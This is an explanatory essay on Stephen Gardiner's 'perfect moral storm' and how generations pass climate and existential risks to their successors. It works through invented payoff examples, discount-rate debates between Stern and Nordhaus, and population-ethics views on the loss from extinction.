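# The perfect moral storm and existential risk: how present people are tempted to pass dangers on to the future

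## The perfect moral storm and existential risk: the basic ideas

The perfect moral storm is an analysis of why people who agree that a catastrophe must be prevented may still fail to prevent it. Stephen Gardiner, a philosopher at the University of Washington, first developed it for climate change, where the gap between agreement and action is easy to see. In 1992 the nations of the world adopted a convention to protect the climate for present and future generations. Yet global greenhouse gas emissions reached a record high in 2024, 2.3 per cent above 2023, according to United Nations figures cited in Gardiner's *Paris in a Stormy Climate*. Ignorance does not explain this, because the basic science is well known, as Gardiner (2013) points out, and national and international reports keep repeating it.

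Gardiner (2006) argues in *A Perfect Moral Storm* that climate change has peculiar features which get in the way of hard choices. Even if philosophers settled every difficult ethical question about the climate, such as how far to cut emissions and who should pay, people might still find it hard to act. The name comes from Sebastian Junger's book about the *Andrea Gail*, a fishing boat caught at sea where three bad storms met. Gardiner's "storms" are obstacles to ethical behaviour, each serious alone and worse in combination. Together, they also make people vulnerable to what he calls moral corruption, which means distorted thinking about a moral problem in ways that suit the thinker.

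### The global storm

Gardiner's first two storms share the same three characteristics. The first is the dispersion of causes and effects, because carbon dioxide from any chimney mixes into the atmosphere and affects the climate everywhere. The second is the fragmentation of agency, since a vast number of people, firms and governments cause the warming and no single body directs them. The third is institutional inadequacy, the lack of any authority able to set a limit and enforce it. These characteristics make up the global storm when they are applied across space, to countries that exist at the same time.

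Economists and political scientists usually model this situation as a prisoner's dilemma. The term comes from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Gardiner states the dilemma for pollution in two conditions:

- **PD1:** Cooperation is collectively rational. Every agent would rather have all of them restrict pollution than have none of them do so.
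- **PD2:** Restricting one's own pollution is individually irrational. Each agent who is free to choose prefers to go on polluting, whatever the others do.

The following example uses invented numbers to show the conflict. Two countries, A and B, each choose whether to restrict emissions, and a higher number means a better result for that country.

| | B restricts | B pollutes |
|---|---|---|
| **A restricts** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
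| **A pollutes** | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

A does better by polluting whether B restricts (4 against 3) or pollutes (1 against 0). The same is true for B, so both pollute and each gets 1, although each would have got 3 if both had restricted.

A tragedy of the commons is essentially the same dilemma with many parties and a shared resource. The ecologist Garrett Hardin described herdsmen on a common pasture, each tempted to graze more animals than the land can support. Suppose there are ten herdsmen, and an extra animal brings its owner a gain of 1 but does 2 units of damage to the grass. All ten share the damage equally, so the owner bears only 0.2 and has a net gain of 0.8. But if all ten add an animal, each gains 1 and loses 2, leaving everyone worse off than before.

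The standard remedy, which Gardiner takes seriously, is for the parties to agree to punish defectors. Hardin called this "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon". In the table above, a fine of 2 for polluting would make restricting A's better choice whatever B does, since A would get 3 by restricting and 2 by polluting if B restricts, and 0 rather than minus 1 if B pollutes. Communities often solve commons problems, especially when the parties also deal with one another over other matters, as countries do over trade and security. Gardiner argues that if climate change were only a tragedy of the commons, that would be fairly encouraging news.

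He gives several reasons why even this part of the problem is harder than the model suggests. Uncertainty about national effects weakens PD1, because some governments may suspect that their country would gain from a warmer world, or at least lose less than its rivals. Emissions come from the energy supply that whole economies depend on, so powerful interests resist change. The symmetrical payoff table also leaves out an unfairness between countries, since rich countries have emitted the most, while poor ones stand to suffer the most and have little means of holding the rich to account.

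### The intergenerational storm

Gardiner thinks the three characteristics cause more serious trouble when applied across time. In *We Never Had Paris*, Gardiner (2026) quotes an Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change estimate that 15 to 40 per cent of an emitted pulse of carbon dioxide stays in the atmosphere for more than a thousand years. Much of the harm from burning coal therefore comes long after people have enjoyed the heat and light. By the time people see that things are bad, past emissions have already made it unavoidable that they will get worse.

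Agency is also more fragmented across generations than across countries, because countries can sign treaties or even merge, while the people of 2026 can never negotiate with the people of 2226. Existing institutions do little to solve this problem, since politicians plan for the next election or the length of a career. Each generation can therefore take benefits now and leave the burdens to its successors, who have no way to respond. Gardiner calls this ongoing situation the tyranny of the contemporary, and he isolates its logic in the Pure Intergenerational Problem, a model in which generations never overlap.

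The two storms interact in a way that the ordinary commons story leaves out. That story assumes that each government represents its present and future citizens. If governments instead mostly serve people now alive, they may have little desire for the strict regime that the remedy requires. They may settle for an agreement that addresses the dispute among present countries but leaves later people exposed. Gardiner calls such a measure a shadow solution.

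The same point settles a dispute about which game fits the problem. The philosophers Rory Smead and Ronald Sandler proposed the stag hunt, in which each hunter can catch a hare alone, but all would do better by catching a stag together. No hunter gains by leaving once the others have joined, so the difficulty is getting everyone to start. Gardiner (2013), in *Reflecting on A Perfect Moral Storm*, replied that governments biased towards the living may regard weak climate action as the stag. If so, they already have what they want, and better coordination would not help future people.

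Gardiner later argues that governments truly devoted to their citizens in the distant future would lose most of their reason to defect, so PD2 would fail. This seems too quick, because a country that cared deeply about its descendants would still gain if other countries paid for the cuts, unless the danger were so great that its own contribution plainly mattered to those descendants. His more modest claim, that the commons model assumes away the conflict between generations, does not depend on this argument.

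### The ecological and theoretical storms

The 2006 article describes three storms, the third of which is theoretical. Later versions add an ecological storm, in which humans take the benefits of fossil fuels and pass part of the harm on to animals, plants and whole ecosystems. Van Jaarsveld (2023), in *Can African Environmental Ethics Help in Weathering Gardiner's Storm?*, explains that Gardiner thinks this should trouble everyone, because those who value nature for its own sake will object to the harm directly, and those who care only about people must still consider that humans depend on the ecosystems being damaged. The ecological storm is the least developed of the four, and the reviewer of Gardiner's 2011 book for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews thought his treatment of it inadequate.

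Gardiner's "theoretical storm" is the problem that even the best moral and political theories give poor guidance about the long-term future. They are weak on scientific uncertainty, what generations owe one another, the moral standing of nonhuman nature, and "contingent persons", people whose existence depends on what is decided now. If a policy changes who will be born, it is hard to say that it made those people worse off, because without it they would not have existed. Gardiner still regards it as fairly secure that nobody may impose catastrophe on the future for modest benefits today, but the details leave room for clever counterarguments.

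Van Jaarsveld argues that moral theory has more to offer than Gardiner suggests, because African traditions that treat land as held in common by the dead, the living and the unborn already supply duties to future people and to nature. This is a fair reply to the theoretical storm but a weaker one to the other three, since Gardiner's thesis is that people may know their duty and still be tempted to neglect it.

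### Existential risk

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. The second outcome includes a collapse of civilisation that some people survive but humanity never recovers from.

Most climate damage is not of this kind. Gardiner cites an estimate that up to 630 million people live on land below the annual flood levels projected for 2100. Rising water would bring them or their children great suffering, but there would still be people to move inland, build walls, demand compensation and condemn those responsible. Damage from extreme warming is harder to classify. United Nations projections give a 10 per cent chance that warming will pass 3.3°C by 2100 under current policies, and some researchers associate 4 to 5°C with disasters that threaten all of civilisation. Even such a disaster would be existential only if humanity could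 never recover from it.

Extinction removes the later generations on whom the intergenerational storm seems to depend. No one is left to bear the harm, complain about it or learn from the mistake. The victims are the people alive at the time and, on some views, everyone who would otherwise have lived. Whether never existing can be a loss to someone is a question about contingent persons, so extinction falls within the theoretical storm.

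The threat of extinction might make cooperation easier, because living people have their own lives to protect. The economists Stephen DeCanio and Anders Fremstad made a similar argument about climate change. They argued that the main barrier to an agreement may be that leading governments have not grasped how grave the danger is, and that concern for national survival could move them once they do. Gardiner objects that this leaves out the conflict between generations.

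A simple calculation supports him for dangers that are slow or uncertain. Suppose a hazard has a 1 per cent chance per decade of ending humanity. The risk is about 3 per cent over thirty years and about 26 per cent over three centuries. If removing the hazard is expensive, a government that looks thirty years ahead may decide that a 3 per cent risk doesn't justify the expense, and leave the hazard to its successors. Generations can therefore pass on a risk of disaster much as they pass on damage, and most that do so will not see the disaster happen. The argument from survival is much stronger where the danger is large and near.

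### How far the analysis reaches

In 2006 Gardiner defined a perfect storm as an "unusual" convergence of harmful factors, but his 2026 definition omits the word "unusual". Two of his critics, Daniel Shahar and David Schmidtz, show why the word caused trouble. They accept most of his account of climate failure but object that the metaphor suggests freak weather and singularly bad luck, when failure on a problem this difficult is normal for global diplomacy.

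Gardiner largely agrees about the luck. He notes that "unusual" can mean "not routine" or "unlikely", and that he never needed the second sense. He describes the core features of the storm as "basic standing threats", meaning that they are fundamental, persistent and to be expected. His plausible instances include nuclear proliferation, long-lived nuclear waste, soil erosion from intensive agriculture, artificial intelligence, financial deregulation and ocean acidification. He expects problems of this kind to become central to human life over the next few centuries. He maintains that they still differ from everyday politics, because most public issues do not combine all the storms in strong form, and existing institutions were not designed for those that do.

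Gardiner allows for "degenerate" cases, in which some storms are weak or missing, and he also expects governments to take limited action that looks like progress. This makes his analysis flexible enough to fit a wide range of problems, so the presence of a case on his list does not show that it belongs there. He does limit his explanation of climate failure, claiming that the analysis is a necessary and central part of it but not sufficient, since economic structures and older injustices also matter.

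Any test of the analysis on a new case has to keep three questions apart:

1. Does the structure fit? That depends on who gains, who bears the cost or the risk, when it falls due, and whether anyone can enforce restraint.
2. Is thinking distorted? A bad incentive is no proof of this, since people may describe quite candidly a choice that they find hard to resist.
3. Who is to blame? Neither a bad incentive nor a distorted debate settles the matter.

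Gardiner writes that his interest in moral corruption is in "how to fight it, not who to blame for it", and his main concern is the health of public debate. The philosopher Dale Jamieson fears that people could destroy the global environment without anyone being responsible, because ordinary ideas of responsibility fit harms that an identifiable person does to someone nearby.

Gardiner answers with the case of a city without police. If every officer in upstate New York resigned and order broke down in Albany, the duty to restore it would fall first on the city and the state, then on the federal government, because citizens have delegated such tasks to them. If all of these failed, the citizens would still have a duty to press the existing institutions to do their job or to set up new ones. In the meantime, it would be wrong for them to send in looting parties.

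## A model of generations that pass costs to their successors

Gardiner published the Pure Intergenerational Problem in 2003, in the philosophy journal *The Monist*, and used it again in *A Perfect Moral Storm*. In this model, generations are related only by their order in time. Each generation dies out before the next one begins, so nobody can bargain with, repay or punish anyone from another generation.

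*Accepting Collective Responsibility for the Future* (Gardiner 2017) adds two more assumptions. The first is that each generation's preferences concern only what happens during its own time. The second is that each generation must make decisions about goods whose costs and benefits fall at different times. A front-loaded good benefits the generation that produces it and leaves most of the cost to later ones, as cheap energy from coal does. A back-loaded good puts its costs on the generation that produces it and benefits later ones, as a deep repository for nuclear waste would.

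Under these conditions, a generation will pass the buck by producing too many front-loaded goods and too few back-loaded ones, unless something such as a moral conviction stops it. Gardiner regards the excess of front-loaded goods as the clearer wrong because it burdens people who have not consented and are not compensated. Neglecting back-loaded goods is wrong only if each generation owes its successors some long-term investment, which he considers a modest assumption. In *Protecting future generations*, he argues that buck-passing plausibly occurs in both climate change and nuclear protection.

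He states the problem for pollution in two conditions, which resemble those of the prisoner's dilemma:

- **PIP1:** Cooperation is collectively rational for most generations. Almost every generation would rather have all of them restrict pollution than have all of them overpollute.
- **PIP2:** Restricting pollution is individually irrational for every generation. Each one, when it has the power to choose, prefers to overpollute, whatever the others do.

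### A worked example

The figures in this example are invented. A generation that overuses a resource gains 3, and each of the next two generations loses 2 as a result. A generation that restrains itself gains nothing and does no damage.

| Generation | Result if all overuse | Result if all restrain |
|---|---|---|
| First | +3 | 0 |
| Second | +1 | 0 |
| Third and every later one | −1 | 0 |

The first generation inherits no damage and keeps its whole gain. The second gains 3 and loses 2. From the third onward, each generation gains 3 but loses 4, because the two generations before it overused the resource. All of these later generations would have been better off if every generation had shown restraint, so PIP1 holds.

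PIP2 also holds, because overuse adds 3 to a generation's own result whatever other generations do. If the fifth generation inherits damage from the third and fourth, it can overuse the resource and finish at −1, or restrain itself and finish at −4. Its restraint would save the sixth and seventh generations 2 each, so they would gain 4 in total while it gave up 3. But the generation that stops the overuse does worse than any other in the series, and its successors are free to start again.

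### Why this is worse than a prisoner's dilemma

Everyone in an ordinary prisoner's dilemma would gain from a binding agreement, and so has a reason to look for one. The first generation in Gardiner's model has no such reason, because it does better when everyone overpollutes. The same is true of the second generation in the example above, since the damage takes two generations to build up. A third generation might have felt bound by an agreement that its predecessors had kept, but it has little reason to honour one that they ignored, so the first refusal undermines the whole agreement.

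The usual remedies are also missing between generations. Countries exist at the same time, so they can in principle set up an authority to fine polluters, though they may find it hard in practice. The sixth generation cannot fine the fifth or reward its restraint with a later favour, because the fifth is dead.

The philosopher Kevin Sauvé raised a similar difficulty for David Gauthier, who tried to derive morality from agreements among self-interested people. Gauthier's answer to the ordinary dilemma is "constrained maximisation", a settled disposition to cooperate with others who have the same disposition. According to *Intergenerational Cooperation and Distributive Justice* (2020), Sauvé argued that this disposition cannot solve the dilemma between generations. The reason is clear in Gardiner's model, where an earlier generation gains nothing from the cooperation of later ones.

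Like many writers, Sauvé called his problem a prisoner's dilemma. Gardiner rejects that label for his own model, comparing its use to calling a harmony game, in which cooperation is everyone's best choice, a "friendly" prisoner's dilemma. The label matters in practice because people who think they face a prisoner's dilemma will look for a treaty with enforcement, and may end up with a shadow solution.

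### How delay multiplies the damage

The worked example keeps the damage constant, but delay often increases it. Each year of inaction on climate change adds to the warming that later people must cope with. It also allows more investment in fossil-fuel power stations and pipelines, which makes a later switch more expensive. When Gardiner wrote in 2006, emissions were growing by about 2 per cent a year, which would raise them by 22 per cent in ten years and 35 per cent in fifteen.

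Delay can also create new victims. Suppose climate change already threatens generations A, B and C. If A acts, the harm ends with C, but if A does nothing, D and E suffer too. A would then have harmed people it could have spared entirely, and on some moral views this is worse than failing to help those already in trouble.

In Gardiner's most disturbing case, generation A's delay may push generation D past a dangerous climate threshold, and D may then have to emit more greenhouse gases to survive, at the expense of F. If self-defence can sometimes justify harming innocent people, D may be doing nothing wrong. F may later be in the same position towards H. Gardiner compares this prospect to an arms race between generations, and it is one reason he doubts that worsening climate change will by itself drive governments to cooperate.

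Gardiner's phrase "tyranny of the contemporary" also expresses a complaint about power that does not depend on how much damage anyone does. Earlier generations hold arbitrary power over later ones and never have to answer to them for using it. A generation that happened to leave the world in good order would still have held that power, much as a kind despot still has subjects who depend on his remaining kind. Gardiner connects this with domination, exploitation and political legitimacy. A compensation fund might repair a loss, but it would not give later people a say in whether to run the risk. This helps to explain why he also wants a global convention to design institutions for future generations.

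### When the danger is extinction

The following illustration also uses invented figures, but replaces the cost with a risk. A new technology gives the generation that adopts it a gain of 5, but has a probability *p* of causing human extinction within that generation's lifetime. Extinction would mean a loss of 100 for the living and 10,000 for their potential successors.

A generation that considers only itself will compare the gain of 5 with an expected loss of 100*p*, so it will accept the gamble only if *p* is below 5 per cent. If it gave its successors equal weight, it would compare 5 with 10,100*p* and refuse any risk above about 0.05 per cent. A selfish generation therefore accepts risks up to about a hundred times greater than an impartial one would.

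At a risk of 2 per cent, the selfish generation expects a net gain of 3 for itself, but the expected loss for everyone, including successors, is 197. Each later generation makes the same selfish calculation and also gambles. The chance of surviving ten such gambles is 0.98 to the tenth power, or about 82 per cent. After thirty-five gambles, it is slightly below half.

The wish to survive deters a generation only from risks to itself above the 5 per cent threshold, so it gives little protection against small risks that many generations take. Delay can remove that protection completely. Suppose that the risk is 10 per cent. A generation that would bear the risk itself expects to lose 10 in order to gain 5, so it refuses. If the risk falls one generation later, the first generation gains 5 safely. Every later generation also gains 5 but inherits an expected loss of 10, for a net result of −5.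 PIP1 and PIP2 both hold, as they did for pollution.

Passing on a risk is still different from passing on a cost. In the pollution example, the third generation has identifiable losses. But a generation that takes a 2 per cent risk of extinction and survives leaves its successors no damage, and they may even be glad of the technology. If it dies out, it has no successors. No generation that ever lives is worse off because of the risks its predecessors took, so PIP1 is false if it applies only to generations that at some point exist. It is true only if we count people who would have lived, as the figure of 10,000 does. Someone who thinks that nobody loses anything by never existing would set that figure at zero, and could object to the risk only because it endangers the living.

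The Pure Intergenerational Problem therefore fits inherited hazards, such as weapons that outlast the governments that built them, better than gambles whose outcome each generation learns in its own lifetime. But an inherited hazard can make a gamble more attractive. If earlier generations have ruined the climate, a desperate generation may value a risky technology that could rescue it at 20 instead of 5. If it were self-interested, it would then accept a risk of up to 20 per cent.

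### Overlap, parental love and economic growth

One objection to the model is that real generations overlap. Grandparents, parents and children can trade with one another, and a chain of trades might reach people the first traders will never meet. *The Climate-Pension Deal* describes such a bargain. Each generation lives for two periods, and the young make "green transfers" to the old. The policy's net benefits arrive only after the first generation has died.

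In the pollution example, such a bargain could work but might fail. Restraint costs the first generation 3, so the second must pay it more than 3. The second saves only 2, so it will pay only if it expects to collect more than 1 from the third generation, which also saves 2. All three can gain because the two later generations together save 4. But the third generation already enjoys the cleaner world when its turn comes to pay, and it can refuse.

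The bargain therefore needs an institution that people trust to last, as many people trust a public pension. Preventing a harm three hundred years away would take a chain of many such bargains, any of which could fail. The victims would also have to pay not to be harmed, which comes close to the "intergenerational extortion" that worries Gardiner. He accepts that overlap between generations complicates his model but denies that it solves the basic problem, which seems right for distant harms.

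Living people also depend on the unborn in ways that the model leaves out. Investors buy long-term government bonds, and companies pay for research, partly because they expect future taxpayers and customers. If people came to believe that humanity would soon die out, much of this activity would become pointless long before it did. The living thus have an economic reason to want successors. They have less economic reason to protect those successors from harms that investors do not foresee, or that will come after all present bonds have matured.

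Another objection is that parents love their children, so no real generation cares only about its own time. How much difference this makes depends on how far the concern extends. If people in the pollution example give half weight to losses in the next generation and quarter weight to losses in the one after, damage of 2 to each counts as 1.5 in their decision. That is still less than the gain of 3, so they go on polluting. In the extinction example, by contrast, a weight of just over 1.5 per cent on the successors' loss would make a generation refuse the 2 per cent gamble. Even slight concern for later generations can matter when the stakes are this large, though it would still allow smaller gambles.

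Governments may not reflect this concern accurately either. Gonzalez, Lazkano and Smulders (2014), in *Second-best national saving and growth with intergenerational disagreement*, modelled overlapping generations under a government that adds up its citizens' preferences. They found a bias towards the present, because people care only imperfectly about later generations, and also a pull towards the future, because people care only imperfectly about living people older than themselves. Altruism within families therefore does not guarantee that a government will give enough weight to future generations.

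Gardiner gives more weight to "obliviousness" than to selfishness in explaining the tyranny of the contemporary in climate policy. By obliviousness he means that existing institutions have no good way to register the concern people really have for the future. Voters may care about their great-grandchildren, but elections and markets give them few ways to express that concern, so policy looks much as it would if nobody cared. Whether people do care enough is, he says, an empirical question. He allows that some of the tyranny also comes from "ruthlessness", or indifference to everything except one's own interests, and some from "shallowness", a mistaken idea of what those interests are.

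Appeals to self-interest, such as pointing out that renewable energy has become cheaper, can persuade even ruthless people to protect future generations. But these appeals work only while protecting future generations is also profitable. If it is always profitable, Gardiner says, the case was never a true tyranny of the contemporary.

If economic growth makes later generations much richer, it will be harder for them to complain of poverty, but they can still complain that others harmed them without their consent. Their wealth may make it seem reasonable to leave them some of the burden, and economists often give it as one reason for discounting future benefits. Suppose that growth adds 10 to the result of every generation from the third onward. Each then finishes at 9 instead of −1, far ahead of the first generation's 3, but each would have had 10 if its predecessors had restrained themselves.

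The objection is stronger where the growth comes from the polluting activity itself. Burning coal damaged the climate, but it also powered factories and railways whose benefits later people inherited. A fair estimate of the harm to successors has to subtract such benefits, and in some cases there may be no net harm. The objection is much weaker for extinction, since no later generation would exist to enjoy the wealth.

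### Safety as a public good

Writers on existential risk usually explain the neglect of safety in economic terms. One person's use of a public good leaves no less for others, and people benefit whether or not they pay for it, so too few of them pay. The Intergenerational Justice Review (2022) describes protection from existential risk as a public good that is both global and intergenerational. The philosopher Toby Ord makes a similar argument, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom has pointed out that even a world government might capture only the benefit to people now alive.

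The economist and Australian politician Andrew Leigh gives this account in the Australian Treasury's *Address at Giblin Lecture, University of Tasmania* (2026). If one country makes its laboratories safer, every country benefits, so each has a reason to wait for the others. Future people have the largest stake in survival, but they cannot vote, bargain, buy insurance or sue. Companies and governments also gain more from building powerful technologies than from making them safe, because the benefits of safety spread to their rivals.

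A simple calculation shows how the conflict between generations differs from the conflict between countries. Suppose a safety measure costs 10 and brings people now alive benefits worth 50, split equally among a hundred countries. Each country would gain only 0.5, so none will pay for the measure alone, but all would gain from a treaty to share the cost. Suppose instead that the measure costs 100 and is worth 50 to the living and 5,000 to their successors. If governments consider only the living, a treaty will not help, because the living would lose even if every country paid its share.

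The public-goods account explains more completely why safety is scarce, because it covers both calculations, while Gardiner's model covers only the conflict in the second. But calling safety an undersupplied good can make the failure sound like a lack of generosity. A government that declines to fund an asteroid survey fails to provide a benefit, but one that builds a dangerous pathogen puts other people at risk. Leigh recognises that some technologies raise both growth and extinction risk, but Gardiner's distinction between front-loaded and back-loaded goods makes the moral difference easier to see.

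Leigh also reports evidence that the living have a large stake of their own. In 2025, the economist Charles Jones estimated how much a society should spend on reducing existential risk from AI, starting from what people will pay for small reductions in their own chance of dying. Even with no weight on future generations, some versions of his model justify spending 1 per cent of national income every year, and his baseline selfish version justifies more than 8 per cent.

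If these estimates are roughly right, societies that spend far less are neglecting their own interests as well as those of their successors. The Pure Intergenerational Problem cannot explain why they neglect their own interests, because the generations in it look after themselves. Free-riding between countries may explain some of it. Leigh also blames the limited evidence about disasters that have never happened and the small political reward for preventing them. His explanation is compatible with DeCanio and Fremstad's hope that governments would do more if they understood the danger, at least where it threatens people now alive.

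## The Stern Review's discount rate and disagreement about the value of preventing extinction

To compare a cost today with a harm in two hundred years, economists use a discount rate, the percentage by which they reduce the value of a cost or benefit for each year of delay. Their dispute about the right rate illustrates Gardiner's idea of theoretical inadequacy well, since his central example is the treatment of climate change in standard neoclassical economics.

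In 2006 the economist Nicholas Stern led a review of climate change for the British government. He saw no good reason to care less about people because they live later, with one exception: humanity might die out before the benefits of a policy arrive. He allowed for this by discounting future well-being by 0.1 per cent a year. An extinction risk of 0.1 per cent a year amounts to about 9.5 per cent over a century (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰). Stern's calculation uses this alarming figure only to reduce the value of future benefits slightly.

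### The Ramsey formula

Stern and his critics worked from a formula that economists trace to a 1928 paper by the Cambridge mathematician and philosopher Frank Ramsey:

**r = δ + ηg**

- **r** is the discount rate for money and goods.
- **δ** (delta) is pure time preference, the reduction in the weight of well-being for each year of delay. Stern put the risk of extinction here.
- **g** is the expected yearly growth in consumption per person.
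- **η** (eta) measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people become richer. If η is 1, doubling a person's consumption halves the value of an extra dollar to them. If η is 2, the value falls to a quarter.

William Nordhaus, an economist at Yale, used higher figures than Stern for every term.

| | Stern | Nordhaus |
|---|---|---|
| δ | 0.1% | 1.5% |
| η | 1 | 2 |
| g | 1.3% | 2% |
| **r** | **1.4%** | **5.5%** |
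| Present value of $1 trillion of damage in 200 years | about $62 billion | about $22 million |

On Stern's figures it would be worth paying up to $62 billion today to prevent the damage, nearly 2,800 times as much as on Nordhaus's. Most of the gap comes from their different figures for growth and η. If Nordhaus had adopted Stern's δ and kept his other figures, his discount rate would have been 4.1 per cent and the present value of the damage about $320 million.

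Nordhaus defended a high η as a measure of aversion to inequality between generations. He reasoned that if later people will be richer, poorer people now have less reason to make sacrifices for them. Beard and Kaczmarek, in *Existential Risk, Astronomical Waste, and the Reasonableness of a Pure Time Preference*, recount how Stern and his co-author Taylor replied to an example in which η is 3. At that value, a dollar is worth 125 times as much to someone with a fifth of a rich person's resources as to the rich person. A government could take money from the rich, lose 99 per cent of it and still do good by giving the rest to the poor. Stern and Taylor asked whether Nordhaus wanted such huge transfers within the present generation.

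Nordhaus also based his rate on the interest people earn in financial markets, and there is a serious argument for doing so. If protecting the climate brings a lower return, people could invest the money elsewhere and leave their successors better off. At 5.5 per cent, $22 million invested today would grow to a trillion dollars in 200 years. Broome (2025), in *Philosophy protects the climate*, objects that present markets do not represent the preferences of future generations. The argument also assumes that somebody sets the money aside and that the next six or seven generations leave it alone. Even if the fund survived that long, it could not compensate anyone for extinction.

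Stern (2014), in *Ethics, Equity and the Economics of Climate Change Paper 2*, says that many discussions of discounting contain serious errors, partly because they pay too little attention to how large the damage could be. The size of the damage affects the discount rate because g, the growth rate in the formula, depends on the climate. If warming made people poorer by 1 per cent a year, with η at 2 and δ at 0.1 per cent, the discount rate would be minus 1.9 per cent, so a dollar lost in the future would matter more than a dollar lost now.

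For extinction, δ matters more than the rest of the formula. The rest adjusts for future people being richer, since an extra dollar may do less good for a rich person than for a poor one, but a rich person's death is no smaller a loss. With Nordhaus's δ of 1.5 per cent, a life in 200 years counts for about a twentieth as much as a life today, compared with about four-fifths with Stern's 0.1 per cent.

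Ramsey called pure time preference "ethically indefensible", but it has defenders. Beckerman and Hepburn (2007), in *Ethics of the Discount Rate in the Stern Review*, complained that Stern had ignored agent-relative ethics, which allows people to care more about those close to them. The philosopher Andreas Mogensen has applied a similar idea to whole generations, in which the living are together allowed to care more about the next generation because its members are their children. This is a reasonable account of whom to help first, but it does much less to justify harming people who live later, since parents may feed their own child before a stranger's but may not poison the stranger's child to save money.

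### Which risks belong in the rate

Stern's figure of 0.1 per cent a year is far too high for natural disasters alone. An article in the Intergenerational Justice Review cites an upper limit of 1 in 870,000 a year for extinction from natural causes, about 870 times lower. Stern's figure is closer to Toby Ord's estimate of a 1 in 6 chance of existential catastrophe over the next century, or about 0.18 per cent a year. But Ord's estimate covers more than extinction, and he offers its components only as rough orders of magnitude that could each easily be three times too high or too low.

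Nearly all the risk in Ord's estimate comes from human activity, so people could in principle reduce it. This is a problem for any single value of δ. Beard and Kaczmarek explain that Stern's figure represents background risk, which does not depend on the decision at hand. An official choosing a carbon tax may treat the chance of an engineered pandemic as background, but an official setting rules for laboratories can't, because the rules may change it. Following the economist Yew-Kwang Ng, Beard and Kaczmarek argue that when a risk arises from the decision itself, the full loss must count, including all the well-being that extinction would prevent.

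### The Paradox of Doom

Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Paradox of Doom*, argue that people who acknowledge a higher risk of extinction become more impatient, and so have less reason to invest in preventing it. In their model, each person faces a constant yearly chance *m* of dying, and humanity faces a constant yearly chance *M* of extinction. A selfish person discounts the future at a rate of roughly *m* plus *M*, because either event would stop that person from enjoying it.

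Someone who cares equally about every member of a family line can ignore *m* as long as births replace deaths, because descendants will enjoy whatever that person does not live to see. That leaves only *M*, because extinction ends every family line at once.

Suppose, for example, that a project costs 80 and will bring a benefit of 100 in fifty years. If people believe that *M* is 0.1 per cent, the benefit is worth about 95 today and they go ahead. If they come to believe that *M* is 1 per cent, the benefit is worth about 61 and they drop the project. Growiec and Prettner fear a vicious circle in which greater danger makes people more short-sighted, and short-sightedness increases the danger. This would differ from the buck-passing in Gardiner's model, because people who cared about their descendants as much as themselves could still fall into it.

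The argument treats extinction risk as beyond people's control, and its conclusion depends heavily on that assumption. Suppose that each year of human survival is worth 1 unit. If humanity faces an unavoidable extinction risk of 1 per cent a year, the expected value of its future is 100 units. Suppose also that a safety measure would remove a separate, one-off extinction risk but requires a sacrifice of 3 units. People who think the one-off risk is 1 per cent value the measure at 1 unit and refuse it. If they then learn that the risk is 5 per cent, they value the measure at 5 units and accept it, so acknowledging the danger has made them more willing to act.

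If they also learn that the unavoidable risk is 2 per cent a year, the expected value of the future falls to 50, the same measure is worth 2.5, and they refuse it again. A higher estimate of a risk therefore weakens the case for a preventive measure only when the measure would not reduce that risk.

Growiec and Prettner accept only one exception, for cases in which people believe that an intervention will lower the risk. This exception is very large, because preventive measures are the interventions that people expect to lower the risk.

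The effect may also be small. Growiec and Prettner cite an average discount rate of about 33 per cent a year in experiments with adults, and about 5 per cent in models of whole economies. Raising *M* from 0.1 to 1 per cent adds little to either, and reduces the value of a benefit ten years away by only about 9 per cent. Their argument is purely theoretical, so it is still unclear whether frightened people save less or demand more protection. But it does identify a real danger in fatalism, since people who expect several unavoidable disasters have less reason to prevent an avoidable one, and a convenient excuse for enjoying the present.

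### What is lost if future people never exist

A discount rate determines how much a future life counts if somebody lives it. Moral theories differ deeply on the separate question of whether it is a loss if that life is never lived.

The puzzle about contingent persons, which the philosopher Derek Parfit called the non-identity problem, shows how hard this question is. Suppose a government can either conserve its coal or burn it. The choice affects where people work, whom they meet and when they have children, so after two centuries no one alive would have existed under the other policy. If burning the coal has damaged the climate but these people's lives are still worth living, they cannot claim that the policy made them worse off. Most people still think the government did something wrong, but it is hard to say whom it wronged.

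On the total view, the best outcome is the one with the greatest sum of well-being, whoever enjoys it. This avoids the non-identity problem, because if a policy changes who will exist, and those people are worse off than the people who would have existed in their place, the sum is smaller. The view also makes extinction an almost unlimited loss. If eight billion people were alive at any time over the next million years, and each lived for eighty years, there would be 100 trillion people in total, and those alive today would be less than 0.01 per cent of them.

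Person-affecting views hold that an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for somebody. In their strict form, extinction is terrible for the eight billion people who die but does not harm those who never exist. The strict form also has the unwelcome implication that the coal policy wrongs nobody, provided that later lives are worth living. Some philosophers therefore adopt looser versions, which compare how well off people are under each policy even when different people would exist.

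Non-welfarist views count things other than well-being, such as the survival of art and science, the continuation of what earlier generations began, or people's right not to have others gamble with their lives. On many of these views, extinction is worse than eight billion separate deaths, but the extra loss need not grow with the number of possible descendants. Marina Moreno supports a similar limit with a different argument in the Intergenerational Justice Review. She argues that people who refuse to add up the claims of separate individuals will not conclude that the distant future matters far more than the present.

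On all these theories, killing everyone now alive is wrong. They differ on how much more to spend for the sake of people who might never exist. A government that wants to spend little can appeal to a strict person-affecting view or, if the people at risk will certainly exist, choose a high discount rate instead. Shulman and Thornley (2024), in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, report that the White House office that reviews regulations tells agencies to use rates of both 3 and 7 per cent. A trillion dollars of damage in a century has a present value of about $52 billion at the lower rate and $1.2 billion at the higher one, so officials can find respectable support for very different policies.

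Nordhaus had reasons for his discount rate, and person-affecting views have many sincere defenders, so a choice of theory is not evidence of bad faith. People who disagree about theory can also still agree about what to do. In *Debating Climate Ethics*, Gardiner and David Weisbach disagree about whether philosophical ethics is useful for climate policy, but both make rapid decarbonisation the main aim. Nordhaus also supported a carbon tax. If every respectable theory requires more than governments are doing, disagreement between theories is no excuse for inaction.

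### Cost-benefit analysis for the living

Shulman and Thornley argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis requires doing more to prevent global catastrophes, which they define as events that kill at least five billion people. Using Ord's estimates, they put the chance of such a catastrophe from nuclear war, engineered pandemics or AI at 17 per cent or more over a century. For the average American, that means about a 1 per cent risk of dying in one in the next decade, roughly ten times the risk of dying in a car accident.

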